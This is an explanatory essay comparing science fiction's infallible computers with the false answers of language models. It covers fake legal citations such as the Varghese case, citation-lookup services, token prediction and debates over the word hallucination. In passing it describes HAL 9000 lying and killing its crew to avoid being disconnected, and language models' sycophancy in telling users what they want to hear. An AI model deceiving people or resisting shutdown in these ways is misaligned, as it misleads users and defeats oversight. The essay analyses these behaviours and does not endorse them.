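# Science fiction's infallible computers and the false answers of language models

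## Machines that look up answers and machines that predict text

Computers in science fiction have a reputation for answering questions correctly or saying that they lack the data. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce many true answers but also some that are fluent, specific and false. The best-known examples are citations to nonexistent court cases. Several writers have argued that decades of stories about all-knowing computers prepared people to believe chatbots.

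The difference shows when two machines receive the same request for a court case that does not exist. One is the *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, which the American nonprofit Free Law Project runs to look up citations in CourtListener, its free collection of court opinions. An American case citation gives the volume and page where a case begins, so "576 U.S. 644" means page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*, where *Obergefell v. Hodges* begins. The service's documentation includes a request for "1 U.S. 200", a citation that does not exist. The reply contains the status code 404, the message "Citation not found", and an empty list where the opinion would go.

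The other machine, an early chatbot, supplies a case name, a court and a page number. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. One faulty citation reads "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It has all the parts a lawyer expects, but the case at page 348 of volume 995 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* About a quarter of the citations from the oldest models tested, of the GPT-3.5 generation, pointed to a different case or to no case at all. That share fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

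### How each machine arrives at its reply

A lookup system is a database or search tool that compares a query with its records and returns any matches. If there are none, it returns nothing. The Free Law Project service has a separate code for each possible outcome of a request, and it never makes up a case. It rejects "33 Umbrella 422" as a bad request because the text looks like a citation but names no known series of law reports. "1 H. 150" is ambiguous because "H." can stand for three series. Two of them have a case at that page, so the service returns both and lets the user choose.

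However, "not found" describes only the database, and the item may still exist. For *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a LawSites reporter ran a brief through a checking tool built on CourtListener. The tool caught the citations that the reporter had made up but also rejected some real ones. Cases cited only by a number from Westlaw, a commercial database, got the same message as the invented ones, and others failed because the brief abbreviated a party's name. Coverage also changes over time. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) put the database at nearly ten million citations, and it now holds more than eighteen million. A lookup system can therefore miss a real case, and it can also repeat a mistake that somebody typed into a record.

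A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might follow. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A case citation therefore comes out in fragments: part of a party's name, then "v.", then another name, then the digits of a volume number, each plausible given the text before it. No step in this loop checks the finished citation against a register of cases. The model also has no equivalent of the empty list that a database returns when it finds no match. An essay on the blog aphyr (2026) points out that every possible input to a language model produces some output. That output can be "I don't know", but only when the model gives those words enough probability relative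 to a specific answer.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the text before it, a task called next-token prediction. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions by training it further on sample conversations and rewarding the kinds of reply they want.

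Post-training can make a model more accurate or less. In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the model to search the web for current information and to make fewer false statements when relying on its internal knowledge. OpenAI also gave the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Explanations that cover only next-token prediction leave out post-training, which the chatbots people use have also been through.

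Most chatbots no longer work from the model alone. In retrieval, a search system finds documents and passes them to the language model, which then answers from them. This combines the two kinds of machine, and some vendors promised that it would eliminate false answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reports that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, tested against that promise, gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 working as a general chatbot. Those figures describe products of 2024, but the limitation behind them is more lasting. Retrieval helps, but the search can find nothing, and a text predictor still writes the reply.

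### Confabulation, abstention and calibration

A confabulation is a fluent, plausible but false output presented as fact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also uses the word in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), both for false content that a system presents confidently and for output that contradicts the prompt or the system's earlier statements. Most other writers call the phenomenon "hallucination".

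Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know" or "insufficient data". It is built into a lookup system, but a language model has to learn it.

A language model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right. For example, if it assigns a probability of 70% to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. Good calibration does not prevent confabulation, because even a perfectly calibrated model that answers all hundred questions gives about thirty false answers, and a reader who sees only the prose cannot tell which they are. Calibration helps that reader when the system shows its probabilities or declines to answer when they fall below some threshold.

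Some researchers who study uncertainty use "confabulation" in a narrower sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that steers the software's choice among likely tokens. In their example, a model asked a medical question about the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRASG12 "C", and sometimes KRASG12 "D", even though its instructions are identical. OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the paper, describes such a model as making something up for "no reason".

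The narrow sense excludes several kinds of false answer. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training text will repeat it on every run, and Farquhar and colleagues count that as a different fault with a different cause. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. The narrow sense suits their purpose, which is to detect errors by asking the same question several times, but it fits court records badly because a legal brief preserves only one output. Nobody can tell from the brief whether the model would have invented the same case on another run, so only the broad sense applies to such a document.

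### Lies, errors and bullshit

Much of the early argument about chatbots was over which verb to use for their false statements. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. Lying therefore requires a belief and an intention, and it is disputed whether a language model has either. An ordinary error requires neither, and not every error is a confabulation. A program that sorts a table wrongly, for example, has made an error without asserting any false fact about the world. Willison made this distinction in 2025 after readers objected to the remark that hallucination had become "so much less of a problem". Willison explained that the remark concerned confident false statements of real-world fact, such as the wrong winner of a sporting event, and that models still made other mistakes "all the time".

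The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he distinguishes it from lying: bullshit need not be false, and the bullshitter may not want to deceive anyone about the facts, but hides the nature of the enterprise. Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, applied the word to chatbots, arguing that a chatbot that produces confident falsehoods is not malfunctioning. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the idea in the 2024 paper from which the Language Log post takes its title. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that chatbots produce at least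 the soft kind. Whether chatbots also produce the hard kind depends on whether a program can have intentions.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT is a bullshit machine because it cannot care about truth. This case for the term "soft bullshit" is perhaps too quick, since a thermometer cannot care about truth either, and people don't call its readings bullshit. The argument needs the further premise that chatbot text looks like sincere assertion, which is reasonable. A more serious difficulty is that "indifferent to truth" describes pretraining better than it describes a finished product whose developers rewarded it for factual accuracy. The term also does not help in counting false answers, because if indifference is the test, a chatbot's correct citations are bullshit just as much as its invented ones.

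Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit. They say all three words borrow from human perception, action or thought, and none helps anyone understand the mistakes. NIST partly agrees, and a footnote in its framework mentions the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. But "confabulation", the word NIST prefers, comes from psychiatry, where it describes a patient who fills a gap in memory with something false and believes it. Although every term in use has this problem, "confabulation" at least implies neither perception nor intent to deceive, and it refers only to false outputs.

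The choice of verb matters somewhat in practice because each verb suggests a different remedy. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a possible liar may question it, expecting to get the truth. According to Lissner, a lawyer whose ChatGPT brief made international news asked the program whether it had made things up and received a firm denial. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a text predictor would expect the second answer to be no more reliable than the first, and would check the citation in a database.

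### The comparison with science fiction

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the information scientist Chirag Shah, both of the University of Washington, compared language models with the computers of science fiction. In *All-knowing machines are a fantasy* (December 2022), they wrote that decades of science fiction have taught people to expect computers that give instant access to seemingly limitless knowledge through a friendly or sinister voice. In extracts published in Mind Matters' *Why We Should Not Trust Chatbots As Sources of Information* (2022), they call the fictional machine "a convenient plot device" that gives characters whatever information the writer needs them to have, and say engineers should not mistake it for a plan.

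They then gave two reasons why language models could not fill the role. First, the models produce text that people find compelling, with no accountability for whether it is true. Second, no machine can hold a complete and fully correct body of information, because none exists, so people with a real question usually do better by refining it and weighing where the possible answers come from. The second reason is an objection to the fantasy itself and would apply to any technology, even a flawless database.

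In early April 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, posted that "we accidentally invented computers that can lie to us". Readers replied that a program without intentions cannot lie. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) agreed that the models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" and that treating them as people is a mistake, but still defended using the word "lie". New users were being misled every day, and the culture had taught them that an AI is "an all-knowing computer, incapable of lying". Willison thought "ChatGPT will lie to you" would warn them better than an explanation of the difference between hallucination and confabulation. Willison knew the difference, having helped to review an Ars Technica article on the subject that appeared at about the same time. The post does not test whether the blunt warning works better.

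Willison wrote in that post that the models "fail spectacularly" at logic puzzles, basic arithmetic and producing citations. The first two claims are now out of date. In November 2026, his weblog quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that AI was opening up "a whole new continent of mathematical truth" (Willison, 2026). The problem with citations has lasted longer. In his August 2025 post on GPT-5, Willison said he instinctively avoided asking a model without search for web addresses or paper citations.

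Bender, Shah and Willison all assume what might be called the infallible-computer trope, the convention in fiction that a computer's answer is correct and that the computer says so when it cannot answer. They also assume that the trope shaped what people believed about real machines, but those beliefs could have other sources. In *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Ted Selker points out that people first used computers to calculate trajectories and add up columns of figures, and that they still expect accurate, specific results. Someone who had never read science fiction could have learned to trust computers by using a pocket calculator. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it, and this tendency may not depend on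 fiction.

The comparison rests on three claims, any one of which could be true even if the others were false. The first is that computers in science fiction gave the right answer or reported that they had insufficient data. The second is that next-token prediction explains why language models do the opposite. The third is that the fictional computers led early users and lawyers to trust citations that language models had fabricated.

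## What computers in science fiction say when asked a question

The first claim is about stories, so readers can test it against them. A fictional computer can answer a question correctly, answer it falsely or abstain, and the infallible-computer trope rules out only false answers. An answer is correct if it is true in the world of the story. A computer that reports a fault in a faster-than-light engine is right if the engine has that fault, even though no such engine exists in reality.

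### A computer that never guesses

Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) follows one question through ten trillion years. In 2061 two tipsy technicians bet five dollars on whether humanity will ever be able to reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe that will eventually put out every star. They ask Multivac, a computer with miles of front panels. It prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER", and the bet is off. Later generations ask five more computers: the Microvac on a family's spaceship, the Galactic AC, the Universal AC, the Cosmic AC and finally one called simply AC. Each gives almost the same reply, though the last three add "as yet".

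The machines answer other questions readily. When an immortal named Zee Prime asks the Universal AC where humanity began, it shows him the galaxy. It then tells his companion that the original star has exploded and is now a white dwarf. Nobody checks these answers, and nothing in the plot contradicts them. The narrator says that by the end, the computer has answered every question but one.

This fits the trope about as closely as a story can. The Cosmic AC gives its usual reply even when asked how long it will need to gather enough data. But when asked whether the problem might be insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, it makes the bold claim that no problem is, though it has no more data than it had a moment earlier. A mathematician might object, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Asimov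 does not treat the claim as a mistake, and the story ends with the problem of entropy solved.

"Insufficient data" is also an incomplete explanation of why AC can't answer. Once AC is alone in a dead universe, it has collected all the data there is, but it still needs "a timeless interval" of computation to work out how the facts fit together.

The computers' abstentions are honest, but the people in the story ignore or misread them. Jerrodd, the father on the spaceship, reads the Microvac's printed abstention, tells his frightened daughters that the computer "will take care of everything when the time comes", and destroys the slip. Thousands of years later, a man called VJ-23X hears the Galactic AC abstain and says "See!", as if it had confirmed that entropy cannot be reversed. A lawyer would make the same mistake by taking a database's "not found" as proof that no such case exists. Naomi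 Cooperman, in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, an essay on the story's language, observes that the reply recurs for generations while humanity's course stays the same.

Bender and Shah called the all-knowing computer a plot device, and Multivac's abstention is one too. If Multivac had guessed in 2061, the guess would have settled the five-dollar bet and ended the story. Fredric Brown's very short story *Answer* (1954) depends on the opposite behavior. Its characters link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies at once, "Yes, now there is a God", and kills the man who tries to switch it off.

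### The ship's computer in *Star Trek*

In the original *Star Trek* television series (1966–69) and in *The Next Generation* (1987–94), the crew of the starship *Enterprise* talk aloud to the ship's computer. Most of what it tells them is true.

In the episode *Darmok* (1991), the *Enterprise*'s computer works as a lookup system. The crew meets aliens who speak in allusions that nobody aboard can follow, such as "Darmok and Jalad at Tanagra". The ship's counselor, Deanna Troi, asks the computer to search for "Darmok". It begins to list an emperor on one planet, a mythical hunter on another, a colony and a frozen dessert. When Troi asks how many entries there are, it says forty-seven. A search for "Tanagra" produces more. One planet appears in both sets of results, which helps the officers work out that the aliens are referring to a myth. The Free Law Project's service similarly lists the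 possible matches for an ambiguous citation.

The computer also abstains from answering. In *Remember Me* (1990), Dr. Beverly Crusher's shipmates vanish one after another, and the computer has no record that they ever existed. When nobody else is left, Crusher asks why a ship that needs a crew has only one member, and the computer replies, "That information is not available". She then asks about the nature of the universe and learns that it is "a spheroid region, 705 meters in diameter". This answer is correct, because an accident has trapped her in a tiny bubble universe, and the figure helps reveal this. It still sounds like a confabulation, because it is precise, calm and absurd. The scene probably works only because viewers expect the computer to be right even when it contradicts common sense.

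Some fictional computers withhold information they have. In *Computer recalcitrance on Star Trek*, Steve Anderson describes a 1968 episode, *Assignment: Earth*, in which an agent who has traveled back in time has to win an argument with a computer. It will not obey until he proves his identity, and recognizing his voice is not enough. This is access control rather than abstention for lack of data. The commentary is part of *Chaos and Control*, Anderson's online study of computers in American film and television from 1950 to 1980.

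Vector's *The Librarian, The Computer, The Android, and Big Data* (2023), an essay that draws on 774 *Star Trek* novels, describes the computer as a service worker whom the stories keep in the background. It notes that translation is one of the computer's services and is often invisible. Almost every conversation with aliens therefore depends on output that nobody checks. The writers need the translations to be reliable, because if one might be wrong, the episode has to be about that, as in *Darmok* and a few others.

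### What a count of the dialogue can show

Benett Axtell and Cosmin Munteanu, researchers at the University of Toronto Mississauga, analyzed the scripts of *The Next Generation*. According to the University of Toronto's *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, Axtell read 69,355 lines of dialogue and found 1,372 exchanges between characters and computers. The computers included those that run the elevators, the food replicators and the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. Axtell sorted the exchanges into seven categories: commands, questions, statements, passwords, "wake-up" words, comments and conversation. About 95% were brief and functional. For example, Captain Picard says "Tea. Earl Grey. Hot" and gets tea. In *Q Who* (1989), when a new ensign says "please" to a replicator, the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, says "we don't ordinarily say please to food dispensers around here".

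The 95% figure describes the style of the exchanges, not their accuracy. An elevator that goes to Deck Five has not made a true or false statement. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, reproduced in TidyTuesday's *Star Trek commands* (2021), the computer often gives no spoken response, so it could have stated a falsehood in only some of the 1,372 exchanges.

Axtell and Munteanu also released their data, which include a column for whether "the interaction resulted in an error". Neither the abstract nor the documentation gives a total for this column, and a total wouldn't be enough to test the first claim, because the column doesn't separate false answers from commands that the computer failed to carry out. No column records whether a spoken answer was true or whether the computer declined to answer for lack of data, so someone would have to code the replies again for both.

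Row counts in the public version can overstate the number of exchanges, because an exchange gets a separate row for each type and setting it falls under. Harrington (2021), in *Star Trek voice commands*, counted 708 rows of computer speech and 1,506 of human speech. Harrington then trained a program to tell the two apart by their words alone, and it was right 89% of the time on lines it had not seen, so the ship's computer evidently has a recognizable way of talking. Accounts also differ on the number of exchanges. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) cites the same study for 587 interactions, perhaps because it counts a subset.

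The computers of *Star Trek* sometimes go wrong. *10 Times The Computer Went Bonkers on Star Trek* (2024), published on the franchise's own website, says that erratic computers have been part of the series from the beginning. One of its examples is *Evolution* (1989), in which tiny robots escape from a teenager's science experiment and cause chaos on the ship. In *The Practical Joker* (1974), an episode of the animated series, the *Enterprise* flies through a strange energy field and its computer starts playing tricks. When asked a question, it replies, "That is for me to know and for you to find out". When Captain Kirk orders it to release three trapped crew members, it makes him say please. Although the computer is misbehaving badly, it does not tell Kirk anything false in this exchange.

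### Machines that answer falsely

The best-known exception to the trope is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL tells a television interviewer that all the computers in its series are "foolproof and incapable of error". It later reports that a unit in the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts bring the unit inside, test it and find nothing wrong. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. When it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it, it starts killing the crew.

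The film does not explain HAL's false report. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, gave a cause in the accompanying novel and in its sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's makers built it to report information accurately and without concealment, but its orders were to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts. This contradiction drove it into something like paranoia. The false report looks much like a confabulation, since it is specific, plausible and stated as fact, but it could also be a lie meant to cut the ship off from Earth. On Clarke's account, HAL would have kept telling the truth if officials had not ordered it to keep a secret, whereas a chatbot can invent a court case without any such order.

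A minor scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* resembles the modern problem of language models' false answers. While playing chess with the astronaut Frank Poole, HAL announces a winning sequence of moves but names the wrong square for its queen. Poole looks at the board, agrees and resigns. HAL has a winning position anyway, so the error doesn't affect the result, and it may have been the filmmakers' mistake rather than a planned hint of trouble. Either way, Poole accepts a fluent, technical and slightly wrong statement from a machine with a good reputation, even though he could check it against the board.

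In Asimov's *Point of View* (1975), written for *Boys' Life*, Multivac has begun to give a different solution each time it works on the same problem. One of its technicians explains this to his young son, Roger, over lunch. Roger suggests that the computer is like a child who has to work all day and gets things wrong on purpose, and that it needs time to play. Of all Asimov's Multivac stories, this one comes closest to confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' narrow sense, because the answers change from one run to the next. But Roger thinks Multivac could answer correctly and is rebelling, whereas a language model can give arbitrary answers without any resentment.

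The robot Herbie, in Asimov's *Liar!* (1941), gives false answers out of kindness. A manufacturing accident has left Herbie able to read minds. Like all of Asimov's robots, it must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids it to harm a human being. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they hope to hear. It assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague is in love with her, and it tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Both answers are detailed and suited to the listener. The mathematician learns the truth when he confronts the director, who has not resigned, and Calvin learns it when she hears that the colleague is about to marry someone else.

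Language models show a similar habit, which researchers call sycophancy. They tend to agree with the user or say what the user seems to want. The outputs are similar, and in both cases an outside check exposes the falsehood while further questions to the machine may not. But Herbie knows the truth from reading people's minds and chooses to hide it, so its answers are lies in the philosophers' sense. A language model that fabricates a citation may have no such knowledge.

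In *The Machine That Won the War* (1961), Multivac may have done nothing wrong. Earth has defeated an alien enemy, and everyone credits the computer. Three of the men who ran the war then confess to one another. The chief programmer had falsified the input because he did not trust the reports he was getting. The man who interpreted the output had altered it because he knew that shortages of staff and spare parts had left Multivac in poor condition. The leader who received the results had not believed them and made his decisions by tossing a coin. Because people falsified both the input and the output, this is not confabulation. The story is about the computer's reputation, since the public believes Multivac is infallible although nobody in charge had used its answers.

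Writers also imagined a machine that is simply wrong. In *Trurl's Machine*, a comic story from the 1960s by the Polish author Stanisław Lem, an inventor builds a thinking machine eight stories tall and asks it what two and two make. It says seven, and gives the same answer after he adjusts it. When the inventor and a friend insult it, it breaks loose and chases them, demanding that they agree. Nobody has fed it bad data or given it conflicting orders, and it is not trying to please anyone. Of all these machines, it behaves most like a chatbot that repeats a false claim when challenged, although Lem attributes its error to bad construction. Any child could catch that error, but a court case invented by a chatbot, with a plausible name and page number, is harder to spot.

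*The Next Generation* has a subtler example. In *Booby Trap* (1989), La Forge needs help with the engines and asks the holodeck to simulate Leah Brahms, an engineer who helped design them. The computer builds a personality from her records and warns that it will not be exact. The simulated Brahms is warm and affectionate. When the real Brahms comes aboard in *Galaxy's Child* (1991), she is brusque, married and critical of La Forge's changes to her engines. The computer had worked properly, filling the gaps in genuine records with plausible detail. This closely resembles confabulation, except that the computer stated its uncertainty at the start. La Forge forgot the warning, and the simulation did not keep repeating it.

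### Why writers blamed the input

Most of these plots eventually trace the error to a person. The reasoning is explicit in *Court Martial* (1967), an episode of the original *Star Trek*, where the evidence that the computer gave a false answer depends on the assumption that computers do not make mistakes. The ship's computer has a recording that shows Captain Kirk ejecting part of the ship too early, which apparently killed an officer. Kirk denies it, but the court believes the recording. Mr. Spock, the science officer, then beats the computer at chess five times. He had programmed it to play as well as he does and says that it "cannot make an error", so every game should have been a draw. He concludes that somebody has tampered with the computer. The officer turns out to be alive and to have altered the recording himself.

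Programmers had a phrase for this way of thinking, "garbage in, garbage out". It was in print by November 1957, in a newspaper article about mathematicians who worked with the US Army's early computers. The idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, recalled in his memoirs that two members of Parliament had asked whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures. He wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind such a question.

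The phrase means only that bad input leads to bad output, which is hard to dispute. People often also take it to mean that good input leads to good output, and the trope depends on this second assumption. If it were true, a wrong answer would always mean that someone had entered the wrong data, written the wrong program or asked the wrong question. Douglas Adams made a joke of this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), where the computer Deep Thought spends seven and a half million years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and answers "forty-two". When its audience protests, it says that it checked the answer thoroughly and that the problem is that they never knew what the question was.

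The second assumption was roughly true of 1950s computers. Mainframes were large central machines that specialists ran for everyone else. The technicians in *The Last Question* feed Multivac its data, put questions into a form it can use and translate its answers, and they can make a mistake at any of those steps. The computer itself carried out fixed instructions, so the same program and data gave the same result. Vacuum tubes did burn out, but designers planned for that. UNIVAC, the American computer whose name inspired "Multivac", did its arithmetic in duplicate circuits and stopped if they disagreed. A fault was therefore more likely to halt the machine than to make it print a believable false answer.

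UNIVAC also gave the public a reason to trust computers over people. On election night in 1952, the television network CBS used it to forecast the US presidential race. From early returns, it predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower, with 438 electoral votes. The polls had suggested a close race, so the staff didn't believe the forecast and adjusted the program until it gave a more cautious one. Eisenhower won 442, and a spokesman admitted on air that people had spoiled a good forecast. Asimov took UNIVAC's election forecasts to their extreme in *Franchise* (1955), in which Multivac works out the result of a whole election by questioning a single voter.

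Anderson finds the same view of error on television. In *Star Trek (1966-69)*, another part of *Chaos and Control*, he describes the ship's computer as a shared mainframe that usually works as intended and "does only what it is programmed to do". He blames any bad behavior on its human makers. His main example is *The Ultimate Computer* (1968), in which a new machine called the M5 takes control of the *Enterprise* and becomes murderous. Its inventor, Dr. Richard Daystrom, had modeled it on his own mind, which turns out to be unstable. *The Practical Joker* is an exception, because an energy field is to blame, but it comes from a different series.

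Anderson writes in *Three Modes of Critique* that film and television gave computers vastly superior intellect but a poor ability to reason at the most basic human level. The machines take instructions too literally or miss the context, and human intuition succeeds where they fail. The romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957), which he links to *The Ultimate Computer* because both are about people who fear losing their jobs to a machine, has a harmless example. When a television network installs a computer in its reference library, the operator mistypes a question about Corfu, and the machine prints out a real poem about a curfew, which is the correct result for the mistyped query.

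The *Star Trek* episode *A Taste of Armageddon* (1967) is a grimmer example. Two planets have fought a war for centuries entirely by computer simulation. When the computers calculate the casualties of an attack, the people they list report to be killed. The figures would be false as reports of real attacks, but the deaths are real because the citizens obey. Kirk destroys the computers, although they are working as designed.

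Few writers or viewers would have known all this from experience. Anderson notes in *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* that most people of the period had only the vaguest idea of how computers worked, and that films and television filled the gap by comparing them to brains. The rule that errors come from people therefore probably had as much to do with drama as with engineering. A scriptwriter needs someone to blame and a fault the hero can find. It would have been hard to build an episode around an error with no culprit, in a machine that kept working normally.

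### How far the trope describes the stories

The first claim holds for scenes in which the computer is part of the setting. When someone on the *Enterprise* asks for a location or a record, for example, the computer usually answers correctly or says that it cannot. The whole plot of *The Last Question* is built on the same behavior. Fictional machines decline to answer in several ways, and the exact words "insufficient data" matter less than the fact that they decline.

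The claim fails for stories about the computer itself. HAL gives a false report, Herbie lies to nearly everyone, Trurl's machine cannot add, and Multivac contradicts itself in *Point of View*. These are famous works by some of the genre's leading authors, and *Liar!* is older than the electronic mainframe. Willison's version of the trope, an all-knowing computer that is "incapable of lying", is the hardest to defend, because HAL, the most famous computer in film, makes almost exactly that claim about itself and then proves it wrong. In both *2001* and *Court Martial*, someone declares the computer incapable of error before the audience learns that it has given false information. The declaration is there to set up the surprise, so quoting it as the view of computers in *2001* misses the point of the film.

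There is no count of how common each kind of scene is across science fiction. Axtell and Munteanu's count suggests that routine exchanges far outnumber dramatic failures in one long series, but it does not measure whether the computer's answers are true. The famous exceptions may be famous because they were unusual. We can't tell from the stories alone whether audiences remember the routine exchanges or the exceptions.

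The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that fictional computers are usually reliable unless something has gone wrong. The plot then reveals that someone altered the records, gave conflicting orders or built the machine badly. With *Booby Trap* as a partial exception, these stories do not prepare anyone for a computer that is working normally, has no reason to deceive and still gives a detailed false answer in the same tone as its correct ones. They also nearly always expose the error before the end, because the story only works if the audience knows about it.

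## Why a text predictor answers where a database returns nothing

Unlike almost every computer in fiction, a language model can give a detailed false answer even when its hardware and program are working correctly. The explanation starts with how the model calculates each token.

### One token at a time

The model produces a reply one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

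The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a reply made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the question.

A database search can find no match, but the software can always pick from these probabilities because they always add up to one. If training gave the model no information about a question, the probabilities may be more spread out, but the software picks from them as usual.

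A model can be likely to give a specific answer even when "I don't know" is its most probable single reply, because the specific answers are more probable in total. Suppose somebody asks for a birthday that never appeared in the training data, and the model assigns 5% to "I don't know" and spreads the other 95% evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a probability of only about 0.26%, but a reply drawn at random will still be a date 19 times out of 20. Always choosing the most probable next token also produces a date. If dates begin with the month, "March" has a probability of about 8% as the first token, because 31 dates start with it, while the "I" of "I don't know" has only 5%. The reply therefore begins with one of the 31-day months, and the most probable continuation is a number.

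A model can still change course partway through a reply, and newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer sometimes do. But a retraction, like any other text the model produces, has to be a likely continuation of the text so far.

### An invented citation, part by part

The most famous product of this process is a nonexistent court case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co. Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". ChatGPT supplied it to a New York lawyer who needed a decision that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability to international passengers. *Varghese* appeared to be such a decision, and the lawyer's side relied on it in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline.

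Most of the citation follows patterns that a model can learn from other citations. American case names often take the form "somebody v. somebody", and in a dispute under the Montreal Convention the second party is usually an airline. China Southern is a real airline. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which printed decisions of the thirteen federal courts of appeals, so the court in parentheses should be one of them. The Eleventh Circuit is a reasonable choice for an airline case because it covers Florida and Georgia, which have two of the country's busiest airports.

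Even the volume number is partly predictable, because it rises with the year. The decisions listed in cite.case.law's index *870 F.3d* date from 2017. Those in OpenJurist's *921 F.3d* and *926 F.3d* date from 2019, so volume 925 fits the year in the citation. The volume comes before the year in the text, so after producing "925", the model only had to produce a matching year.

The page number has no such pattern, because the page where an opinion begins depends on the length of everything printed before it in the volume. OpenJurist lists 130 opinions in volume 921, and a volume can run to more than 1,300 pages, so only about one page in ten is the first page of an opinion. In the real volume 925, page 1339 falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court that begins on page 1291. A model can get the page of a real case right only by luck or if it stored the page during training.

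"Varghese" is a real surname and fits where a party's name belongs, but whether a person of that name ever sued that airline in that court is as arbitrary as a page number. Nobody published the probabilities behind this reply, so this whole explanation is inferred from the form of the citation.

That form is convincing even to people who have been warned. When Judge Castel imposed sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, he noted that counsel for the lawyers who had filed the fake cases had accidentally listed three of those cases among the authorities in a new brief, then caught and corrected the mistake.

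Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, similarly describes an invented academic reference as a likely title, a likely author, a journal that might have published the article, and a made-up identifier. Cao calls this extrapolation, the statistical term for extending a series beyond the known data, and argues that a chatbot that invents a reference is working as designed. The term fits the title and the journal better than the page number, where there is no trend to extend and the model's choice is closer to random.

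### The "is it valid?" test

None of this explains why training leaves a model guessing at page numbers when it could learn to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a group at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, give the most developed answer in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in Nature. They assume that the training data contain no errors, which rules out "garbage in, garbage out" as the explanation, and prove that a pretrained model should still produce false statements.

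The proof has to allow for models that never make false statements. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, give as examples a model that always outputs "I don't know" and one that has learned the training distribution perfectly. The theorem allows for both by relating a model's false statements to how well its probabilities separate true texts from false ones and how well calibrated it is.

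It uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts, and |V| is how many there are. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- E is the set of plausible but false texts, and |E| is how many there are.
- err is the error rate, the probability that a text drawn from the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on an "is it valid?" test.
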